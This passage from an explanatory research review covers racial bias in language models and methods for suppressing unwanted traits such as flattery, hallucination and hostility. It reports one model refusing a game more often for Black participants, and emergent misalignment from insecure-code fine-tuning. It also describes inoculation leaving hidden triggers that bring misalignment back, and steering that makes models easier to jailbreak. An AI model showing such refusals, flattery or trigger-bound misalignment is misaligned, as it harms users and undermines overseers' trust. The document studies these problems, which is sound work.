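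The second half of the explanation, that representing race triggers a safeguard, has less support. None of the experiments observed a safeguard directly. Inserting a racial meaning could change the answers without triggering a safeguard, because races and colors have different associations. Activations from a different prompt might also disrupt the model enough to push its answers towards 50%. The researchers could have checked this by inserting activations from "Color: black and white".

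The 8B model's behavior is another problem for the theory. Its activations carried more racial meaning in explicit prompts than in implicit ones, yet it agreed with 61.1% of the biased explicit statements. If representing race were enough to trigger a safeguard, the model should have rejected many more. The 70B model did reject most of them, but Sun and colleagues ran the patching and insertion tests on the 8B model.

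Later work on other models partly supports their idea. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave similar word tests to models with and without reasoning, meaning that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), reasoning lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18, but it made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Across all the models, reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt and the smallest on skin tone, where the test uses words such as "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest that the effect on skin tone was small because these words have too many meanings unrelated to people. Reasoning also had no clear effect on associations between ordinary, non-social words. Some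 models therefore seem to correct a stereotype mainly when the topic is recognizably social.

The claim that alignment training increases implicit bias is less well supported. The commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) concludes that alignment reduces overt bias and leaves covert bias unchanged. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that bias persists in indirect tasks across seven newer models. But these models made stereotyped choices in 98% of the direct decisions they answered and 82% of sentence completions, the reverse of the pattern in Llama 3 70B. So far, the evidence for an increase comes mainly from one family of models.

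### A feature that mixes race with crime and drugs

In medicine, the concern is that a model will represent a patient's race and use it badly. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied two small open models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. It used sparse autoencoders to look for the features that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a White patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but the best single feature predicted it with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

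This feature responded strongly to "African American". It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

To test whether the feature affects the models' answers, the researchers raised it while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. They prompted the models to state the patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Raising a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and increased it by 9 points in the larger one.

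These increases probably overstate the effect of race alone. The feature also responds to incarceration and fights with the police, so raising it may suggest violence directly. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect, because the researchers had to use features from later layers for them. The middle-layer features they found for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell".

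The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor. In one example, the smaller model labeled the patient African American, predicted belligerence and gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons. A doctor could not have learned from this explanation what the feature had added, whether it was race, violence or both. The explanations in the hiring study had the same problem.

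### From invented patients to real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next asked the models to invent short case descriptions of patients with a given condition, 500 for each. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black, first with no change, then with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and then with the feature set to zero:

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature set to zero |
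|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. Ahsan and Wallace don't set a target share, and the right one is not obvious because fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy really are more common among Black women. But the original shares are clearly exaggerated, and a medical student who learned from these cases would be misled about who has each condition.

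The results were very different on real notes. The researchers took records of hospital stays, inserted either "African-American" or "white", and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also tested both models on written scenarios about patients who should receive pain medication. Changing only the patient's race changed the answers in all five tests:

| Test | Model | Odds of "yes" for a Black patient, compared with a White patient |
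|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 16% higher |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 20% higher |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 67% higher |
| Pain medication | 2B | 19% higher |
| Pain medication | 9B | 18% lower |

This time, the researchers set every feature they could find for race or ethnicity to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap stayed the same in three of the five tests and narrowed slightly in the other two. For fibroids, the odds were still about 58% higher for Black patients. Removing the features from five layers at once did not work any better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests, but in the cocaine test it overcorrected, making "yes" more likely for White patients.

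Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is spread across many features in a long note and mixed with clinical information. If so, removing the features labeled "race" would leave most of the signal in place, another case of redundant encoding. In the hiring study, by contrast, the instructions failed and the edit worked. Neither method is reliable enough to use without testing it on the actual task.

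### Representing an attribute and relying on it

Ahsan and Wallace wanted to stop race from influencing the models' answers where it is irrelevant, without removing the models' ability to represent race. A model represents an attribute if its activations contain information about that attribute. It relies on the attribute if changing only the attribute changes the answer.

If a doctor asks a language model to calculate a patient's kidney function with the 2021 equation, race should not affect the result. But if the doctor asks why a Black patient's estimate fell when the hospital changed equations, the model needs information about race and the old multiplier to answer. Erasing race from the model might prevent race from affecting the calculation, but it would also leave the model unable to explain why the estimate fell.

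A developer can test whether a model relies on race as the hiring study did, by changing the race and comparing the answers, but the change must be clear enough for the model to detect. When Cyberey and colleagues used first names to test financial decisions, the measured gender bias grew as the names became more distinctly male or female, and approached the bias they found by changing the model's internal representation of gender. A small gap with ambiguous names may therefore only mean that the model didn't detect gender.

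Someone also has to decide when an attribute is irrelevant. Ahsan and Wallace think a model should judge the risk of fibroids from the patient's own history, not from how common fibroids are in each racial group. A doctor who wants the most accurate probability could disagree, for the same reasons that support using race in some cancer models.

### Questions that call for different treatment

Most tests of bias in language models reward a model for giving every group the same answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 of these tests and found that a model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32. They wrote a benchmark for what they call difference awareness, the ability to recognize when a difference between groups matters.

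Wang and colleagues divide questions about groups into three types. Descriptive questions are about facts. An example is whether a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion. Normative questions depend on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented. Correlation questions, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as", don't specify whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues left them out because they have no clear right answer.

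The benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets, four descriptive and four normative. In each set, 1,000 questions call for choosing one group and 1,000 call for treating the groups the same. Two scores measure the results:

Difference awareness = correct choices of a group / all questions that call for choosing one

Contextual awareness = correct choices of a group / (correct choices of a group + choices of any group where the groups should be treated the same)

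A model that always treats groups the same scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks the correct one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness. A model that guesses at random scores one third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular bias tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

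The researchers then tried four published prompts for reducing bias on three of the larger models. One prompt stated that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. Nearly every combination of prompt and model lowered difference awareness, especially on the normative questions. The prompts also introduced factual errors. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum in the United States, perhaps because the prompts made the models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged more difference awareness made models distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

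The descriptive results are the stronger evidence that bias prompts can backfire, because a factual error doesn't depend on the reader's politics. A low normative score may only mean that a model's answers reflect different values, for example on affirmative action. Wang and colleagues recognize this and advise users to pick the sets that match their own values.

### Retests on newer models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, returned to the normative questions with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6. They argue that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. To counter this, they have the model first decide whether the situation calls for different treatment, then answer the question. This two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model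 and question set, ahead of methods that included showing the model solved examples.

Asking first whether groups need different treatment may suggest to the model that they do, and the difference awareness score doesn't penalize a model for choosing a group too often. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer. Their better evidence comes from disabling the artificial neurons most associated with recognizing differences. This lowered difference awareness by about 17% on average, much more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons did. The models were therefore using some internal representation of when groups differ.

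Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on formatting. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 22 versions of each prompt. The versions differed only in how they listed the choices and whether the answer came before or after the explanation. For a typical model and question set, format explained 90% of the variation in difference awareness. That calculation compared format only with randomness between repeated runs, so the 90% doesn't measure how large the changes were. But they were large enough to move some models from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom. A small lead on this test is therefore not a good reason to choose a model.

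### When a model discards what a Black person reports

Recognizing race can also trigger a response that harms the people it should protect. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a guessing game. One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model has to judge which urn the chips come from. It sees one chip, then another participant reports the color of a second. The model rates this participant's reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the report is worthless because it is as likely to be false as true. The prompt doesn't reveal that 80% of reports are true.

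Across 6,600 games, the researchers varied only the description of the participant. The table shows how often five models discarded the report by choosing exactly 0.5, and the average reliability they gave when they didn't:

| Model | Discarded, Black participant | Discarded, White participant | Reliability otherwise, Black | Reliability otherwise, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
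| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Luna gave Black participants' reports slightly more weight when it used them, but discarded them five times as often as White participants' reports. Its average reliability over all games was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for White ones. An audit that left out the discarded reports would have found a small bias in favor of Black participants. This is a serious fault in Luna but not a general pattern, since the other models in the table had no clear racial gap in discarding. A sixth model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused to play in 66% of games with a Black participant and 41% of games with a White one.

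Luna often gave 0.5 with the explanation that it had not taken race into account. This fits Sun and colleagues' idea that recognizing race triggers a safeguard, but here the safeguard discarded useful information along with race. The safeguard also seemed to depend on particular words. In English, 65% of Luna's explanations for discarding a report from a "Black" participant mentioned identity. In Spanish, none did for "negro", but 70% did for "afrodescendiente", a more formal term for people of African descent.

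Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant made things worse, as it then discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Letting the models learn from results worked better. Arnold and colleagues ran twelve-round games in which they scored each reliability estimate and revealed whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap between Black and White participants had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five models. Scoring Luna's estimates without revealing whether the reports were true did not help, and it discarded nearly every report.

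This remedy requires someone to be able to check the outcome soon after each decision. A hospital may be able to confirm within days what a patient reported, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

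## Suppressing unwanted traits after training or accounting for them during training

Developers also use steering to change a model's behavior, for example to make it less likely to flatter users, act hostile or invent facts. These traits belong to the model rather than the person it is assessing, and developers usually want less of them regardless of the question. But examples that teach a model a useful skill can also teach it an unwanted trait. The developer can suppress the trait after training or account for it during training, which resembles the choice between deleting a sensitive attribute and modeling it.

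### Side effects of steering

Steering one trait often changes others. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The researchers turned each of 29 features related to social bias and politics up or down and compared the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The model kept most of its general knowledge at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but its accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. This range was the same for all 29 features.

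One feature responds to discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also increased its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. The researchers had labeled the features by the texts that activate them, which is a poor way to predict how they affect the model's answers.

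Turning up a "neutrality and impartiality" feature lowered bias scores in all nine categories of the test. It also slightly lowered accuracy on the test, perhaps because the model sometimes declined to choose between two people even when the text made the answer clear. A "multiple perspectives" feature lowered bias without this loss. Anthropic tested only 29 of millions of features. In a small comparison, ordinary prompts changed the model's answers about as precisely as adjusting features did.

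Later research suggests that steering often has side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviors affected a list of 67 behaviors in three open models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested had a measurable side effect, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Much of the change came from replies becoming either more elaborate or more terse.

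Developers commonly check the safety of steering a model by comparing the direction they want to steer in with the direction for refusing harmful requests, assuming that dissimilar directions won't interfere. Ong and colleagues show why this can fail. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies express uncertainty more often, but steering towards expressing uncertainty made them less thorough. Similarity can't predict these opposite effects because it is the same whichever of the two directions a developer steers in. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A method that estimates how a change spreads through the model's layers did better, correctly predicting whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

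Some side effects of steering involve safety. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found that steering to reduce hallucination, the tendency to make things up, moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Steering to reduce social bias brought only modest gains, possibly because the models already did well on those tests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests but became easier to manipulate with prompts designed to bypass their safeguards, a weakness that a standard test would have missed.

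*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects generally grow with steering strength, and that no method of editing activations is better overall than prompting the model. To reduce these side effects, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, trained a replacement for one component of the model. In two Gemma models, this reduced the rate of harmful replies under steering by nearly two-thirds.

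### How a trait gets into the weights

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can teach the model more than the developer intended. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to a broader set.

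To suppress a trait, developers first find its direction in the model's activations. They compare average activations for replies with and without the trait, much as they would to find a direction for gender. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this direction a persona vector.

Suppose that one number inside the model controls flattery, and that it starts at 0. The developer fine-tunes the model on replies that teach arithmetic but also have a flattery level of 3. Training changes the weights until the model's replies match the examples. The table shows what the weights learn if the developer also changes the number directly:

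| Developer's intervention | Flattery the weights learn | Flattery when people use the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 3 after training | 3 | 0 |
| Add 3 during training, then stop | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the number at 0 during training, then stop | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 during training, then stop | 6 | 6 |

Adding flattery during training works because the replies already match the examples, so the weights don't need to change to produce flattery. Subtracting it has the opposite effect, because the weights must also change to offset the subtraction. If the number is held at 0, no change to the weights can affect it. This example is much simpler than a real model, where several routes can lead to the same behavior, but it correctly predicts some surprising results.

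### Subtracting the trait after training

Subtraction is convenient because the developer can apply it to a finished model, but it also affects everything else that lies along the same direction. Chen and Arditi, who tested persona vectors with colleagues in *Persona Vectors* (2025), later measured this side effect in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also made up more answers to other questions. A model that has seen neither a new fact nor an invention has no basis for distinguishing them, so training it to state new facts can also encourage it to make things up.

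When the researchers subtracted the hallucination vector after training until hallucination returned to its original level, the model's accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell. Adding the vector during training instead led to the same level of hallucination, with 79% accuracy on the new facts and almost no change in general knowledge.

Subtracting a trait after training also tends to leave part of it behind. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Two methods of steering the model towards honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%.

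A developer can't assume that removing one "misalignment" direction will work for every bad dataset. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a Qwen model that gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing a direction taken from that model's own misaligned answers reduced the rate to about 10%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code did not help.

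### Adding the trait during training

*Persona Vectors* also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector is added to activations, not to the finished weights, so the model needs no steering in use.

If the training data don't contain the trait, the table implies that this method will overcorrect, because the weights must learn −3 to cancel the added 3. Chen and Arditi saw something like this when they trained on accurate medical answers while adding vectors for flattery and hallucination. Both traits fell from their normal levels to about zero, and MMLU scores hardly changed. Less flattery is probably welcome, but overcorrection could be a problem for a trait such as caution, which a developer might want to reduce without eliminating.

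An independent test was less encouraging. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on replies that showed flattery or hallucination, which raised these traits to between 89% and 100% on their scale. When they added the matching vector during training at the highest strength they tried, flattery still reached 28% to 76% and hallucination 70% to 95%. One likely reason is that they changed only one layer of each model, whereas Chen and Arditi changed every layer.

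Adding the hallucination vector also made the models refuse many more harmful requests. The training data had weakened refusals, and Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the increase may have come from reversing this. Adding the flattery vector had smaller effects on safety, which were good on some tests and bad on others. General knowledge changed little in either case, so a developer who checked only MMLU would not have noticed the changes in safety. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

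### Asking for the trait in the training prompts

Developers can get a similar effect without changing the activations. In inoculation prompting, which two groups developed at about the same time, they instruct the model in the training prompts to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals, so it had mostly learned the trait that the instruction didn't cover.

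The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. After training, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers but still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset. Drake and Eberstadt found that inoculation lowered the misalignment rate from 4.75% to zero in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code.

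Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change. Their experiments support this. Instructions that don't mention the trait had little effect, and after the researchers taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. But a similar test with a character who writes in capitals was much less successful.

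In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on flattery. They trained a small Gemma model on replies that praised users for correct solutions to math problems. Because the users in these examples were always right, the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Most training prompts with an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct reduced this false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

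They also trained a model on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and hostile. Prompts that asked for "a very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the finished model less hostile and slightly more persuasive. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the trait, because stronger prompts usually inoculate better. This requires knowing about the trait in advance and being able to measure it. In early experiments, the protection also weakened with longer training.

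### When the trait comes back

Inoculation can leave a trait in the model and tie it to certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model behaved well in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when given some harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest. Models without this training did not respond to those instructions this way.

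In another test, the researchers trained a model on data that made it claim to be Adolf Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts in a special format. They inoculated the model by including an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, the inoculated model rarely or never made the claim when given no instruction. When given the training instruction, it made the claim nearly every time, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger it. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the trait returned only when the model was given wording very similar to that prompt.

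The risk seems lower when a model learns from replies that it wrote itself. GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers to trivia questions gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's replies. With its own replies, harmless and opposite instructions no longer triggered the trait. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, which probably resembles this safer case. They also found hidden triggers after mixing bad data with harmless data, so inoculation is not the only method with this problem.

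Several newer studies try to predict or prevent the trait's return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the trait comes back most strongly under prompts whose activations resemble those of the training prompt, which could help developers decide which prompts to test. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that the trait leaked less with a variant called stratified inoculation than with the standard method in all 36 comparisons, and clearly less in 33 of them.

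*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English description of the unwanted trait with an invented token that users can't type. When users typed the English description, models gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after ordinary inoculation and at most 8% of the time after the new method. But the new method failed on tests of flattery and hostile Reddit replies, and one of three models lost some of the behavior the researchers wanted to keep. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token at an earlier stage of training, but related cues in the prompt still increased misalignment.

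### The comparison with averaging out an attribute

Adding a trait while training a language model resembles including a sensitive attribute while training a risk score and then averaging it out. This comparison is the report's own and does not appear in the papers on persona vectors and inoculation. In Pope and Sydnor's method, the regression includes the attribute, so the coefficients on correlated inputs don't absorb its effect. In preventative steering, the added vector supplies the trait during training, so the model's weights don't shift toward it. After training, the developer replaces each person's attribute with the population average in the risk score, or stops adding the vector to the language model.

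An experiment on restaurant reviews by Wichers and colleagues comes closest to the statistical case. They trained a Llama model to predict ratings from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0 to 2. An ordinary model learned to rely on ambiance, and its accuracy fell when the researchers reversed the pattern in the test data. Stating in the training prompt that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings prevented most of this loss. Because the prompt already accounted for the effect of ambiance, the model could learn more from the rest of the review.

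The analogy with regression is weaker for flattery or hostility. A regression estimates an attribute's weight by comparing people who have the attribute with people who don't. If every training reply is flattering, no such comparison is possible, so the developer has to choose how much flattery to add during training. Adding too little leaves some flattery in the model's weights, and adding too much makes the model overcorrect.

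A risk score also predicts one fixed outcome, such as default on a loan, so an analyst can compare its predictions with what happened. A language model writes open-ended text for many purposes, so developers have no single outcome against which to check a correction. They have to rely on tests of selected behaviors, which may not include the one that changed.

A column for race contains only the recorded race, but a direction in a language model can affect several behaviors. The hallucination vector also affected refusals, and a flattery vector might include ordinary politeness. Directions for the same broad trait can also differ between datasets. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from four datasets on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The closest pair scored 0.27, and the others 0.12 or less.

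The two cases also differ in linearity, as they did for the midpoint edit. Removing the added vector could disturb the rest of the model, because the model may have learned skills that work properly only while the vector is present.

An analyst who averages out race controls what goes into the race column, but users of a language model write their own prompts. Some of these prompts may resemble the training instruction closely enough to bring the trait back, so a developer should test an inoculated model with many related prompts, including ones with the opposite meaning.

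### Blocking the trait during training

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Developers look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, using a sparse autoencoder or a statistical method that finds the main patterns in the activations. They remove those directions throughout fine-tuning, then run the finished model without removing them. Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

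Blocking a trait is a form of deletion, but it can work where deleting a column fails because other columns act as proxies. Like the edits that erase race or gender, blocking acts on the concept inside the model, not on the words that suggested it. The model may still find another route to the same behavior, but it doesn't need to become hostile to people to learn to write code. Hostility helps it match the training examples without helping with the developer's real goal, much as neighborhood can predict arrests without improving predictions of crime.

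Nadaf found a stronger effect with a related method in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking a small set of directions during training reduced this to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the directions after training instead eliminated about a third of the misalignment. After training, a trait may depend on more than the directions that first helped the model learn it.

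The model in this experiment also stopped giving the harmful advice in its training data. Losing that advice is no problem, but it means the experiment can't show whether blocking would preserve a useful skill closely tied to the trait. Nadaf found that the model's score for portraying a skilled villain on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50 after a related restriction on its weights. A novelist might object to that loss, as might a company that uses the model to write examples of fraud for staff training.

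Developers also need to distinguish blocking a direction from subtracting it during training. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen models away from misalignment while training them on bad medical advice, and the models became more misaligned once the steering stopped. The misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28% in the larger model and from 24% to 50% in the smaller one, while steering in random directions did not raise it. Based on the flattery example, we would expect this result when the weights have to make up for a subtraction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a milder method than a full block, penalizing training only when it strengthens features linked to misalignment.

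The practical obstacle is finding the right directions to ablate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares concept ablation with stopping training early, and concludes that ablation offers a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment but requires separate interpretability work for each model. In its own experiments with insecure code, models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. A developer who can't identify the concept to block could therefore try stopping earlier, if tests can detect when the trait begins to appear.
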